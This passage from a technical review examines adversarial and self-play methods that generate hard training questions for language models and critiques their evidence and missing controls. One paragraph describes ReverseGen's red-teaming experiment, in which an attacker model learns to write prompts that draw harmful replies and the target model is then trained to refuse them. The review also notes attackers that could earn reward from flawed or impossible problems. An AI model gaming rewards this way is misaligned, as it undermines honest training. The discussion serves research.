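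That last figure, 66.4 percent, conflicts with the main table, which gives 61.2 percent for 200 MultiMedQA questions. The paper doesn't explain the 5-point difference, which is larger than the advantage over full-dataset training on GenomeBench. The reported 95 percent confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 61.1 to 71.7, which is so wide that it only just includes the lower one.

Anantha and colleagues varied the complexity of the questions by changing how many seeds the attacker had to merge. Scores fell with more seeds on two of the three benchmarks. GSMHard scores fell from 63.8 percent with 6 seeds to 59.5 with 10, and GenomeBench scores fell from 64.6 percent with 5 seeds to 53.9 with 10, barely above the untrained model. MultiMedQA scores peaked at 71.1 percent with 9 seeds and dropped to 68.9 with 12. Anantha and colleagues suggest that mathematics and genomics depend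 on applying core principles precisely, and that convoluted questions obscure those principles. A simpler possible explanation is that a question merged from ten others may be more likely to be flawed. Experts could check this by examining a sample of questions at each seed count.

For quality, o3 rated the reasoning attached to each question from level 1 to level 5. The second-highest level gave better training data than the highest, and Anantha and colleagues conclude that "very good but not perfect" reasoning may teach more. But the levels contained very different numbers of examples:

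| Benchmark | Quality level | Examples | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard | 1 | 2 | 47.6 |
| GSMHard | 5 | 8 | 52.2 |
| GSMHard | 4 | 89 | 63.3 |
| MultiMedQA | 2 | 5 | 35.7 |
| MultiMedQA | 5 | 23 | 66.0 |
| MultiMedQA | 4 | 104 | 75.0 |

In these rows the score rises with the number of examples, whatever their quality. As one would expect, training on only two to five examples leaves the score unchanged. Explaining these results doesn't require a theory about imperfect reasoning, and the ratings couldn't support one, because o3's scoring guide covers organisation, explanation, self-checking, detail and clarity but has no separate score for correctness.

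Surprisingly, the medical model scored 66 percent after training on just 23 examples, but only 44.7 percent after training on the full dataset of roughly 20,000 questions. Because 23 questions are too few to teach much medicine, the model more likely learned how to lay out its reasoning and state an answer in the form the test requires. Anantha and colleagues report scores under strict marking, which accepts only the exact answer letter on multiple-choice questions, so a model that reaches the right answer but presents it badly gets no credit. The fast gain from 50 GSMHard questions is consistent with the same explanation.

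### The long-tail claim

Anantha and colleagues base their claim about the long tail on one sentence. They write that, according to an analysis of model outputs they don't describe, their examples contain more varied reasoning and more edge cases than the original benchmark, and so address the tail that benchmarks often miss. They don't list kinds of problems, estimate how often any kind comes up in use, or test the model on rare ones.

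All the reported scores are on the source benchmarks, and a higher score on a benchmark doesn't show that the model has improved on the kinds of problems it leaves out. GSMHard is a particularly poor test of long-tail reasoning because its makers changed the numbers in GSM8K but kept the reasoning. Anantha and colleagues also mention potential for transfer between subjects, but they report no test in which a model trains on one subject and answers questions from another.

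The generated questions may also have a validity problem. In the genomics question that the paper gives as a representative example, a researcher has engineered *E. coli* to make an unusual amino acid, but the yield is too low. The gene edit has caused an unintended mutation nearby that might affect RNA stability, and the bacteria are under oxidative stress. The task is to choose which of five plans would help most.

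One plan is clearly wrong, because it relies on RNA interference, which *E. coli* doesn't have. The solver chose to redesign the guide RNA (the molecule that steers the edit) and then add antioxidants. But a new guide won't undo a mutation that the old one has already caused. A biologist could reasonably prefer another plan, which includes measuring where the pathway is blocked, since nobody has established why the yield is low. The question gives no figures for how much each problem reduces the yield, so there isn't enough information to choose between these two plans. The question is also written as if a synonymous mutation would adjust the enzyme's activity, although such mutations leave the protein's sequence unchanged and usually don't affect its activity.

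So the question has no single determinate answer. o3 gave the solver's reasoning 3.8 out of 5, mostly for its organisation and clarity. The paper doesn't print the attacker's answer, so readers can't tell whether the solver's answer matched it. One example can't establish an error rate, but a web-searching judge accepted this question and the researchers chose to publish it.

### The attack or the teacher?

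The comparison with full-dataset training couldn't show that the attack was responsible for the difference in results, even if every question were valid. The two training sets differ in size, in who wrote the questions and solutions, and in whether another model had failed on the questions. Claude presumably wrote many of the solutions, so NanoFlux is partly distillation. No version of the experiment uses the attackers' questions without selecting for failure, or ordinary benchmark questions with Claude's solutions.

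The missing comparisons matter because changing the teacher, the model that writes the solutions, can change the results greatly. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used the same pipeline with two teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller o4-mini, to generate training data for proving programs correct. With 100 attempts per task, the model trained on Sonnet's data solved 39 percent of the tasks, while the one trained on o4-mini's data solved 15 percent. That 24-point gap is larger than any advantage over full-dataset training in NanoFlux's main results.

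Distillation can raise scores without any attack. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models, each on 1,000 examples from a different mathematics or logic dataset. Keeping the questions but replacing the datasets' answers with a stronger model's produced large gains. They attribute these gains to better formatting and better step-by-step reasoning, which is also the most natural explanation for NanoFlux's medical result.

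Distillation doesn't always help, so researchers can't subtract a standard amount for it and need to run the control to measure what it contributes. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher's solutions to coding problems lowered its score by as much as 10 points on one coding benchmark and by 2 to 4 points on science and mathematics tests.

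### ReverseGen: training the attacker on failures

An earlier project did run something close to that control. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, built ReverseGen, which trains the attacker instead of relying on a prompt. The attacker first learns to write questions that resemble a starting set. It then generates a large batch, software removes near-duplicates, and GPT-4o-mini removes invalid questions and answers the rest. The solver tries them all. Each question it fails (x⁺) forms a pair with one it solves (x⁻), and the attacker trains on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

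loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺)/π₀(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/π₀(x⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the attacker writes a question, π₀ is the same probability before this round of training, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write questions like the failed one and less likely to write questions like the solved one. The cycle can then repeat with the improved attacker.

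In the mathematics experiment, both the attacker and the solver were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The researchers compared the full method with an attacker that had learned to imitate the starting questions but had no preference training. These two arms each used 7,903 questions with solutions from GPT-4o-mini. A third arm used WizardMath, which prompts a model to make existing questions more complex.

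| Training data | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 58.78 |
| WizardMath | 80.05 | 58.75 |
| ReverseGen without failure training | 81.44 | 59.00 |
| ReverseGen | 80.93 | 59.31 |

Training the attacker to cause failures made almost no difference. The solver scored 0.5 points lower on GSM8K, which is about 7 of its 1,319 test questions, and 0.3 points higher on GSM-Plus, an adversarial version of GSM8K. The paper calls the GSM-Plus gain a noticeable improvement of 0.52 percent, which is a relative figure. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

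This is the best-matched mathematics result for any of the three systems covered here, but it is an imperfect test of failure selection. To save time, the researchers built the starting set entirely from questions the solver had already failed, so the control attacker also learned from failures. The experiment therefore measures only what preference training adds. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so it is a weak test of transfer.

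ReverseGen did better at teaching a model to recognise its own uncertainty. The researchers started from multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and trained Vicuna-7B, another small model, to add "I am unsure" to its answers on questions where its repeated attempts disagreed. They measured average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With 2,448 questions in each training set, training on failure-inducing questions raised the score from 0.685 to 0.703, about the same as training on MMLU's own questions (0.701). With 10,000 questions, the score rose from 0.729 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 46.8 to 48.0 percent.

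Some of Vicuna's uncertainty came from bad questions. In one, the task is to find f(g(x)) when f and g are both cubic polynomials. The correct answer has degree nine, but all four of the attacker's options are cubics. The researchers had added a fifth option, "None", for such cases. Vicuna's ten attempts were spread across all five options, so the question scored highly. Such a question may be acceptable for training a model to admit doubt, but it is less useful for teaching algebra.

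Only ReverseGen's safety experiment used clearly separate test sets. After training on prompts that had drawn harmful replies, Vicuna gave no harmful replies on the MaliciousInstruct test. The rate was 4 or 6 percent when the prompts came from an attacker without failure training, and 24 percent before any training. On AdvBench, the rates were 0.4 percent with failure training and about 1 percent without. This is some evidence that targeting failures helps beyond the attacker's own prompts. However, each attacker received the same 10,000 starting prompts and the researchers kept only the successful attacks, so the better attacker probably also supplied more training data. Refusing harmful requests is also a much more uniform skill than solving unfamiliar problems.

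### VAULT: outside tests without a matched control

*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses natural language inference, the same task as Adversarial NLI. The attacker, Llama 4 Scout, receives a passage from SNLI along with similar labelled examples, and writes a statement meant to have a given label. The system discards statements that the solver, a small RoBERTa model, classifies correctly. Three other language models then judge the rest, and the system keeps a statement only if all three agree with the intended label. RoBERTa trains on the kept statements mixed with SNLI data, and the process repeats.

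RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.6 percent on SNLI. It also rose on two datasets that supplied no passages, from 75.0 to 81.0 percent on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7 to 72.0 percent on MultiNLI. The last two appear to be the kind of gains on outside datasets that NanoFlux lacks.

The starting scores are odd, though. A small RoBERTa trained on SNLI scored 75 percent on Adversarial NLI and 20 points less on ordinary MultiNLI. People wrote the statements in Adversarial NLI to fool models, and in Nie and colleagues' experiments RoBERTa did badly on them until it trained on such data. VAULT's results table also includes T5, another family of language models, trained on a large synthetic dataset called GNLI. The biggest T5 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 57.9 percent on Adversarial NLI and 91.8 percent on MultiNLI. A fault in the baseline evaluation would explain RoBERTa's scores, and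 until somebody rules that out, the 17-point gain on MultiNLI is weak evidence for the method.

The comparison data doesn't isolate the effect of the attack either. Kazoom and colleagues compared about 6,000 to 6,600 selected statements per retrieval method with GNLI's 685,000 examples and with simple paraphrases. RoBERTa scored 57.6 percent on MultiNLI after training on GNLI, which they take as evidence that a few targeted examples work better than many untargeted ones. But a different model wrote GNLI, and the smallest T5 reached 82.2 percent after training on it. The study also has no comparison arm using statements from Llama 4 Scout that RoBERTa classified correctly.

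VAULT does provide useful evidence about judges. With one judge, 16,147 statements passed and SNLI accuracy was 91.0 percent. With three, only 6,438 passed, but accuracy was 92.1 percent. The second and third judges rejected 60 percent of the statements the first had accepted. Many of the apparent failures were probably on statements with a wrong or debatable label. For example, one statement was supposed to contradict a description of a girl eating a burrito, but it said that she threw the sandwich away, which she might well have done later.

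### Comparisons with the same teacher

Several projects from late 2025 and 2026 come closer to separating the attack from the teacher. The clearest is by Kessler and colleagues, who went on to compare ways of choosing the seeds for new questions. In each round, the teacher wrote 1,000 new questions and answers from 1,000 seeds. One arm picked the seeds at random. Another picked those where the solver was least sure of its own answer, measured by

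uncertainty = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word j | question, earlier words)

for an answer of n words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). The teacher and the number of examples were the same in both arms, so a difference in scores had to come from the choice of seeds.

Choosing seeds this way generally helped. Random selection needed between 33 and 100 percent more examples to match the best method on each dataset. That range slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because it uses whichever method did best on each dataset, but selecting by uncertainty also had the best overall record. Two methods that tried to keep the seeds varied were hardly better than random, and choosing seeds by a reward model's low scores was worse than random on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

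This is decent evidence that targeting a solver's weaknesses has its own effect, but the effect is much smaller than NanoFlux's headline suggests, since a developer could get the same result by generating up to twice as many ordinary questions. The tests again used the source benchmarks. The questions were also only loosely tied to the weaknesses they were written to address. An individual seed's difficulty barely predicted the difficulty of the question it produced, and the two were related only in averages over whole datasets.

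*S³-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) adds tests on outside datasets, but uses reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote extra questions from the 10,000 training questions on which the model did worst. The extra questions raised exact-match accuracy by 2.8 points on the source benchmark, MuSiQue, and by 4.2, 4.4 and 9.7 points on three other datasets. The gains were larger outside the source benchmark than on it, which is unusual and encouraging.

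But those figures compare extra questions with no extra questions. The relevant comparison here is between hard and random seeds, and for that Goel and colleagues show only training curves, on which hard seeds do better. Training with random seeds became unstable after about 300 steps. The older training method they used as a baseline also tended to collapse, so the instability may have had little to do with the seeds.

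Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, found a larger difference, but they were improving a model's instructions without changing its weights. Across eight benchmarks, adding questions based on random examples lowered the average score from 64.2 to 62.4. Using a record of past failures to guide the questions raised it to 68.2, and deliberately varying the questions around each failure raised it to 72.2. When they trained model weights on the resulting questions, scores rose by 4 to 8 points on three benchmarks, but they did not test random questions in that experiment.

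Their examples also show why a failure on a benchmark may not be worth fixing. In one, an agent asked to follow certain artists on Spotify looked only at the first page of results and missed one. That is a real weakness, and the same mistake appeared in a payments task. In the other, a model correctly identified the actor as Michael J. Fox, but the answer key listed "Michael Andrew Fox". The system recorded this as a failure and wrote new questions to train for it. Learning when this benchmark requires a full legal name will raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

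A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training questions. *Ask to Distill* (2026) compared question writers for coding problems while keeping the rest of the distillation process fixed. A copy of the solver, tuned with reinforcement learning to write questions for that solver and its stronger teacher, did better than either of those models without further training. In geometry, *Socratic-Geo* (2026) reports good results even with a 3-billion-parameter teacher that could see the solver's failures, and attributes them more to that access than to the teacher's ability. Varying the teacher's size shows that a small teacher can be enough, but testing whether the access helps requires a comparison with an equally small teacher that can't see the failures.

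### What before-and-after scores can show

A higher score after training shows that the training set helped on that test. That may be enough for a developer who wants a small model to do well on questions like MultiMedQA's, provided that the test questions stayed out of the seeds. But it doesn't show whether the attack caused the improvement, which NanoFlux could test with two controls. The first would use 200 questions picked at random from all the valid ones, including those the pipeline now discards because the solver answered in the expected way. This would keep the attackers and the judge the same. The second could pair 200 ordinary benchmark questions with Claude's solutions. Fine-tuning on each set would take a few GPU hours.

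The researchers could first test transfer with existing questions by running the model trained on genomics on GSMHard and the one trained on mathematics on GenomeBench. They should also run the control models on both tests. If training on 200 ordinary questions with Claude's solutions raises scores in another subject as much as training on the adversarial questions does, the models have probably learned how to present an answer.

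## Reinforcement learning with a model that learns to write hard problems

The attackers in NanoFlux and VAULT never learn, so they get no better at finding the weaknesses that remain as the solver improves. Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well. In this method, called *self-play*, the attacker and the solver, often copies of one model, take turns learning from each other's output. Self-play is appealing because people don't have to write the problems, and the attacker can adapt them to whatever the solver can't yet do.

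In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained both models without any human-written problems or answers. Most later systems are compared with it.

### How R-Zero works

R-Zero starts from two copies of a base model, which has learned from general text but has had no further tuning to follow instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes mathematics problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the attacker to write problems that split those answers.
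2. The updated attacker writes 8,000 new problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining problems, treating the label as the correct answer.

The next round begins with the improved solver. The attacker's reward for a problem is

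reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − c/B)

where p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, B is the number of problems in the batch, and c is the number of them (including this one) with very similar wording. The last term discourages repetition.

Suppose the solver attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Then p̂ is 5/8, and the reward before the penalty is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. If the problem belongs to a cluster of 8 similar ones in a batch of 64, the penalty is 0.125 and the final reward is 0.625. The problem would pass the filter, since 5/8 lies between a quarter and three-quarters, and the solver would train to answer 12.

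Like the variance p(1 − p), this reward peaks at one half. But p is the share of correct answers, while p̂ measures only agreement. If the right answer in the example is 15, the true solve rate is 25 percent, and GRPO trains the solver to give a wrong answer. In a sample of first-round labels, GPT-4o agreed with 79 percent, and that share fell in later rounds.

The vote also hides mistakes that the solver makes consistently. If a solver subtracts the five small kiwis in nine attempts out of ten, R-Zero labels the problem 185 and discards it as too easy. If it does so in six out of ten, R-Zero keeps the problem and training reinforces the mistake. The filter removes many ambiguous problems, because they tend to produce scattered answers, but it can't detect a misreading shared across attempts, which is a serious gap in a method for finding reasoning failures.

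### First-round gains

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones (MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BBEH), which cover many subjects and types of reasoning. They also trained a solver on problems from an attacker that had no training of its own. These are the average scores for two sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Training | Maths, 4B | General, 4B | Maths, 8B | General, 8B |
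|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 21.9 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| Problems from an untrained attacker | 44.4 | 26.3 | 51.9 | 31.3 |
| First round of R-Zero | 48.1 | 29.7 | 53.4 | 32.8 |

Training the attacker accounts for 3.7 points of the 4B model's 5.5-point gain in mathematics and 1.5 points of the 8B model's 4.2-point gain. On OctoThinker-3B, a small model from the Llama family, it accounts for about a quarter of a point. Two more rounds added about one more point in mathematics for each Qwen model.

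The attacker wrote only mathematics problems, and the general gains probably overstate how well training on them transfers to other subjects. Most of the 4B model's general gain comes from MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 37.4 to 51.7. Two other teams measured much higher scores for the same model before any training: 53.0 in *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and 51.4 in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026). In their tests, R-Zero raised the score by only 2.8 and 2.5 points. Much of the original gain was therefore probably the model learning to state its answers in the form that Huang and colleagues' test accepts. Across four general benchmarks, the other two teams found gains of 2.7 and 4.1 points, which are more believable estimates of the transfer.

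The filter mattered more for transfer than for mathematics. Removing it lowered the 4B model's mathematics average by less than a point, to 47.4, but lowered its general average to 24.3, below the result of training on an untrained attacker's problems. Removing the repetition penalty lowered both averages by about 2 points.

### Checking answers with code or documents

For coding problems, running the code can replace the vote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code checks both the task and the answer. For example, if the task is to predict what a short program prints, running the program gives the right answer.

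A model trained with *Absolute Zero* practises no mathematics problems but still improves at mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the 4B model, *Absolute Zero* raised the average on mathematics and physics by 5.2 points and on coding by 2.0. R-Zero, which practises only mathematics, raised them by 3.8 and 2.2. Each method did slightly better than the other on the subject it hadn't practised. Both may teach general reasoning, or almost any reinforcement learning on checkable problems may teach a base model to finish its reasoning and present an answer. Either way, the subject of the attacker's problems seems to matter less than one might expect.

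Code can check only problems that someone can express as a program. *SPICE* (2025) covers more subjects by having the attacker write questions from documents in a large corpus. The documents are meant to stop the attacker from making up facts. They also give it information the solver lacks, whereas in R-Zero both models start with the same knowledge.

In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, *SPICE* beat R-Zero by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.6 in general reasoning on the 4B model, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 on the 8B model. Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the *SPICE* scores from another team's report, so even the larger differences are uncertain.

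Basing a question on a document doesn't guarantee that the question is valid. Chen and colleagues give an example that an untrained attacker wrote from lecture notes on how ions cross a cell membrane. The solver must pick which of four changes would not increase the flow of ions, but the question relies on "equation (14.2)", which the solver can't see. The answer key lists a larger ion radius, but according to the equation, a larger radius does increase the flow. Two other options are defensible answers, because a lower dielectric constant inside the membrane and a lower temperature would each reduce the flow.

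### Checking the problem and its answer together

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, have the attacker write a reference answer with each problem. A separate judge then accepts or rejects the pair, and the attacker's reward is

reward = V × (1 − solve rate)

where V is 1 if the judge accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Without V, this is the reward that drives an attacker toward impossible problems. With a reliable judge, impossible problems earn nothing, and the attacker can safely look for valid problems that the solver always gets wrong. For training the solver, the researchers keep problems with solve rates between 10 and 90 percent, since GRPO learns nothing at 0 or 100.

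Indefinite integrals suit this design because differentiating is routine and integrating is hard. From the seed function −1/x, the attacker produced this problem:

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx

The answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x, plus a constant. A solver has to find it, but the judge, a symbolic algebra program, only has to differentiate the attacker's answer and compare the result with the problem.

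The attacker learned to write valid problems first and harder ones later. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid pairs rose from 31 to 65 percent. By step 200 it was 76 percent, and the solver's success rate on the valid ones had fallen from 42 to 18 percent.

After three rounds, a 4B solver's first-attempt accuracy rose from 28.8 to 51.0 percent on a set of competition integrals and from 43.3 to 67.8 percent on integrals from textbooks and online sources. R-Zero's best round reached 30.7 and 52.9 percent. This is good evidence that the complete system works better than R-Zero on integrals, but it doesn't show that the judge alone explains the difference, because Lai and colleagues also gave their attacker seed problems and fine-tuned it on examples of problem writing before the first round.

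The integral-trained solver also improved on five benchmarks outside mathematics. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench to 5.8 on HumanEval+, both coding tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 34.7 to 39.6 percent. R-Zero gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points on the same five benchmarks. These benchmarks do test transfer, but the comparison doesn't include a solver trained on integrals without an attacker, so the attacker's contribution is unclear.

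No program can check everything in general mathematics, so Lai and colleagues use DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge while the attacker trains, and GPT-5.4 to check the problems that the solver will train on. Such a judge may filter out false problems but still accept ones that add nothing new. One seed problem gives two equations about a triangle's angles, which imply that the sides a, b and c are in the ratio 13:15:14. The attacker's version adds the condition a/13 = b/15, which already follows from those equations, so it only gives the solver a hint. The answer is still −1/14. Lai and colleagues present this version as an example of a hard generated problem because the base model failed it in every sampled attempt.

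### Formal proof checking and the problem of useless theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The attacker only has to state a theorem, since Lean can check any proof the solver writes. The researchers began with 3,323 formal problems, mostly translated from human-written mathematics, and wanted to solve as many as possible. For each unsolved problem, the attacker writes an easier, related theorem as a stepping stone.

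The attacker's reward is the product of two scores. The first favors theorems that the solver rarely proves, and is zero for those it never proves and for the easiest 30 percent. The second comes from a third copy of the model, the "guide", which rates how relevant the theorem is to the unsolved problem and how simply the attacker has stated it.

This self-play system solved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning run never solved, but it generated 8 million outputs, while that run stopped after 4 million. A fitted curve predicts an eventual solve rate 7 percent higher than that run's. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favors the small model, because it had about 1,600 attempts at each problem, with training in between, and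 the large one had four.

Removing parts of the system shows what the attacker needs:

- Without the guide, the estimated eventual solve rate fell from 67.1 to 65.5 percent. The estimates themselves vary by about 1.1 points, so this is a small effect.
- Without the guide or the unsolved problems as prompts, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the attacker wrote plenty of difficult theorems.
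- With an attacker that never trained, self-play beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than the version without the guide. The solver soon learned everything the fixed attacker had to offer.

The failure without unsolved problems is the most important of these results, because the theorems were formally correct and suitably hard, but practising them didn't help with the problems the researchers cared about. The version without the guide shows that an attacker can meet a difficulty target with useless material. Late in training, over 80 percent of its theorems concluded that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10 percent of the original problems. These theorems' conclusions were also nearly ten times as long as those of the original problems.

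The solver's training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers switched to CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer in every attempt. Most solve rates became 0 or 1, so the attacker had almost nothing to learn from, and self-play lost its advantage over CISPO alone.

All these solve rates are for the 3,323 problems the system was training on. They show that self-play can help solve a chosen list of hard problems, which is useful in itself, but they don't measure transfer to other problems.

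### Rewarding problems that help on a target

INFUSER, Chen and colleagues' system, also targets chosen problems, but it rewards questions according to the expected benefit of training on them. Its attacker writes questions and answers based on 12,260 science textbook passages. The target is 800 SuperGPQA science questions with known answers, and neither model trains on them directly.

At each step, the solver attempts the target questions, and the program computes g, the change in the solver's weights that would most improve its score on them. For each question the attacker has written, the program also computes u, the change that training on that question would cause. The attacker's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

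reward = (g · u) / (|g| |u|)

The reward is positive if training on the question should help on the target and negative if it should hurt. A question with a wrong answer key can be as hard as a good one, but training on it is less likely to help, so this reward covers both validity and usefulness. After 90 steps, the question the attacker wrote from the membrane notes included the formula and had a correct answer key.

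Chen and colleagues ran INFUSER three times and compared the average with other methods on the 8B model:

| Method | Maths and physics | General reasoning | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.1 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
| R-Zero | 28.5 | 37.1 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 30.3 | 37.6 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| INFUSER | 31.5 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 53.3 |

INFUSER's clearest advantage is in general reasoning, the category that includes SuperGPQA. In medicine and coding, which are further from the target, it is at most 0.3 points ahead of the next-best method. On the 4B model, *Absolute Zero* outperformed INFUSER in mathematics and physics, and R-Zero outperformed it in medicine. The reward seems to improve performance near the target, as intended, but there is little sign that it improves reasoning everywhere.

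The evidence that the attacker must keep learning is mixed. In single runs on the 8B model, freezing the attacker cut the gain in mathematics and physics from 7.2 to 2.6 points. A frozen attacker with 32 billion parameters gave a gain of 3.3 points in those subjects but slightly beat INFUSER on general reasoning and medicine. On the 4B model, INFUSER averaged 33.5 across all benchmarks, only 0.4 points more than with a frozen attacker. With 100 or 200 target questions, INFUSER scored about a point lower than with a frozen attacker, presumably because so few questions give a poor estimate of the direction to aim for.

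### Remembering the causes of errors

DiagEvo, by Wei and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's reward but gives the attacker a memory of the solver's errors. Another model, the diagnostician, compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer and describes the first point where the reasoning differs. It leaves out the specific numbers so that the description can apply to other problems. One such error is using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means without checking whether equality is possible, as in the whole-number example earlier in this report.

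The attacker then writes some problems freely and some that target a stored cause, choosing frequent causes more often. The share it writes freely is

1 / (1 + F / (k × F₁))

where F is the number of failures currently recorded under unresolved causes, F₁ is the number after the first round and k is a constant. With k = 1, half the problems are free when F equals F₁, and four-fifths are free once F has dropped to a quarter of that. A cause counts as mastered when the solver's answers to problems about it mostly agree. The filter is also stricter than R-Zero's, because it drops problems where the two most common answers are nearly tied.

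The 8B model averaged 72.3 percent in mathematics after training with DiagEvo, compared with 67.8 with R-Zero and 63.4 before training. Its averages in general reasoning were 38.8, 36.2 and 33.2 percent, respectively. On the 4B model, DiagEvo beat R-Zero by 7.7 points in mathematics and 3.1 in general reasoning. These are among the largest improvements over R-Zero in this group of studies. Wei and colleagues report that the mix of free and targeted problems, the memory updates and the stricter filter all contributed.

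The diagnostician is an instruction-tuned model from outside the loop, so some of its knowledge could reach the solver through the attacker's problems. The effect seems small, since replacing the 4B diagnostician with a 235B one raised the 8B solver's mathematics average by only 1 point.

The diagnoses still depend on the vote. When the majority is wrong, the diagnostician treats a correct attempt as the failure and stores its correct step as an error. A solver that makes the same mistake every time also appears to have mastered the skill.

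### Keeping old attackers

Training a solver against only the latest attacker can make it alternate between weaknesses without improving overall. In a made-up example, one attacker adds irrelevant numbers to problems and another mixes up units. Solver 1 fails on 10 percent of the first attacker's problems and 50 percent of the second's, while solver 2 has the opposite results. If each side responds only to its current opponent, the units attacker is chosen against solver 1, solver 2 then replaces solver 1, the irrelevant-numbers attacker is chosen against solver 2, and the cycle repeats.

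*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every past attacker and solver. Its system, ASRO, tests every attacker against every solver and computes the mixture of attackers that is hardest for the best mixture of solvers. In the example, that mixture uses each attacker half the time, and both solvers fail against it 30 percent of the time. A new solver then has to do well against the whole mixture, so it can't succeed if an old weakness returns.

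ASRO uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to write attackers and solvers as short programs for packing items into bins and planning delivery routes, but doesn't train a language model. The solver's loss is the percentage gap between its result and a reference value, so using 105 bins when the reference is 100 gives a loss of 5 percent. Ke and colleagues report that ASRO's solvers consistently beat solvers that the same search method produced using a fixed set of problems, including on unfamiliar instances.

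There is always some way to pack the items, so impossible problems aren't a danger here. But when the researchers can't establish the best packing, they use a lower bound. If that bound is too low, even a perfect solver appears to fail, and an attacker could earn rewards by finding such cases. Keeping old attackers would be sensible in language-model training too, but success on bin packing is only weak evidence that doing so would improve reasoning about word problems.

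### Is it better than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Comparing a trained solver with an untrained base model makes any of these methods look good, since ordinary reinforcement learning also improves base models a great deal. In Lai and colleagues' general-mathematics tests, it did better than R-Zero:

| Training for Qwen3-4B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| R-Zero, best round | 66.2 |
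| Ordinary GRPO | 67.6 |
| Lai and colleagues' attacker with a judge | 69.0 |

Training without an attacker therefore achieves almost nine-tenths of the gain from the attacker with a judge. The remaining 1.4 points are probably more than chance variation in the test questions would produce, though this estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs. On integrals, the advantage over ordinary GRPO was larger, at 4.3 points after the first round. Lai and colleagues didn't equalise total computation, and training an attacker takes a lot of it.

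In an even simpler control, Chen and colleagues dropped the attacker and trained the 8B solver directly on the 800 target questions, with the same settings and number of iterations. This raised mathematics and physics by 6.1 points and general reasoning by 5.8, while INFUSER raised each by 7.2. The solver had memorised many of the 800 questions, scoring 86.5 percent on them. But on the 9,038 other science questions from the same source, it scored 38.4 percent, and INFUSER scored 39.2. These are single runs, and INFUSER's mathematics and physics average has a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs, so the control may be just as good. It also saves the compute needed to train an attacker.

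Developers who already have human-written problems can also train on model-generated ones. Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model first with R-Zero and then with GRPO on labelled mathematics problems. It scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained only with GRPO on those problems, but it also took more training.

Bailey and colleagues come closest to an equal-compute comparison. They tuned three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods and compared the best one with self-play at the same number of generated outputs. Self-play was ahead throughout. Their problems were also the kind where an attacker should help most, because ordinary reinforcement learning gets no reward from a problem it never solves, while an attacker can supply an easier related problem for the solver to learn from.

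These comparisons suggest that an attacker helps when the available problems are too hard or too few, but otherwise has little advantage over a decent set of human-written problems.

### What an average hides

Benchmark averages can't show whether any of these methods improved the long tail. In the running example, a 10-point gain on every rare kind of problem adds only 2 points to the overall average. A solver could also gain 5 points on a benchmark without improving on any rare kind.

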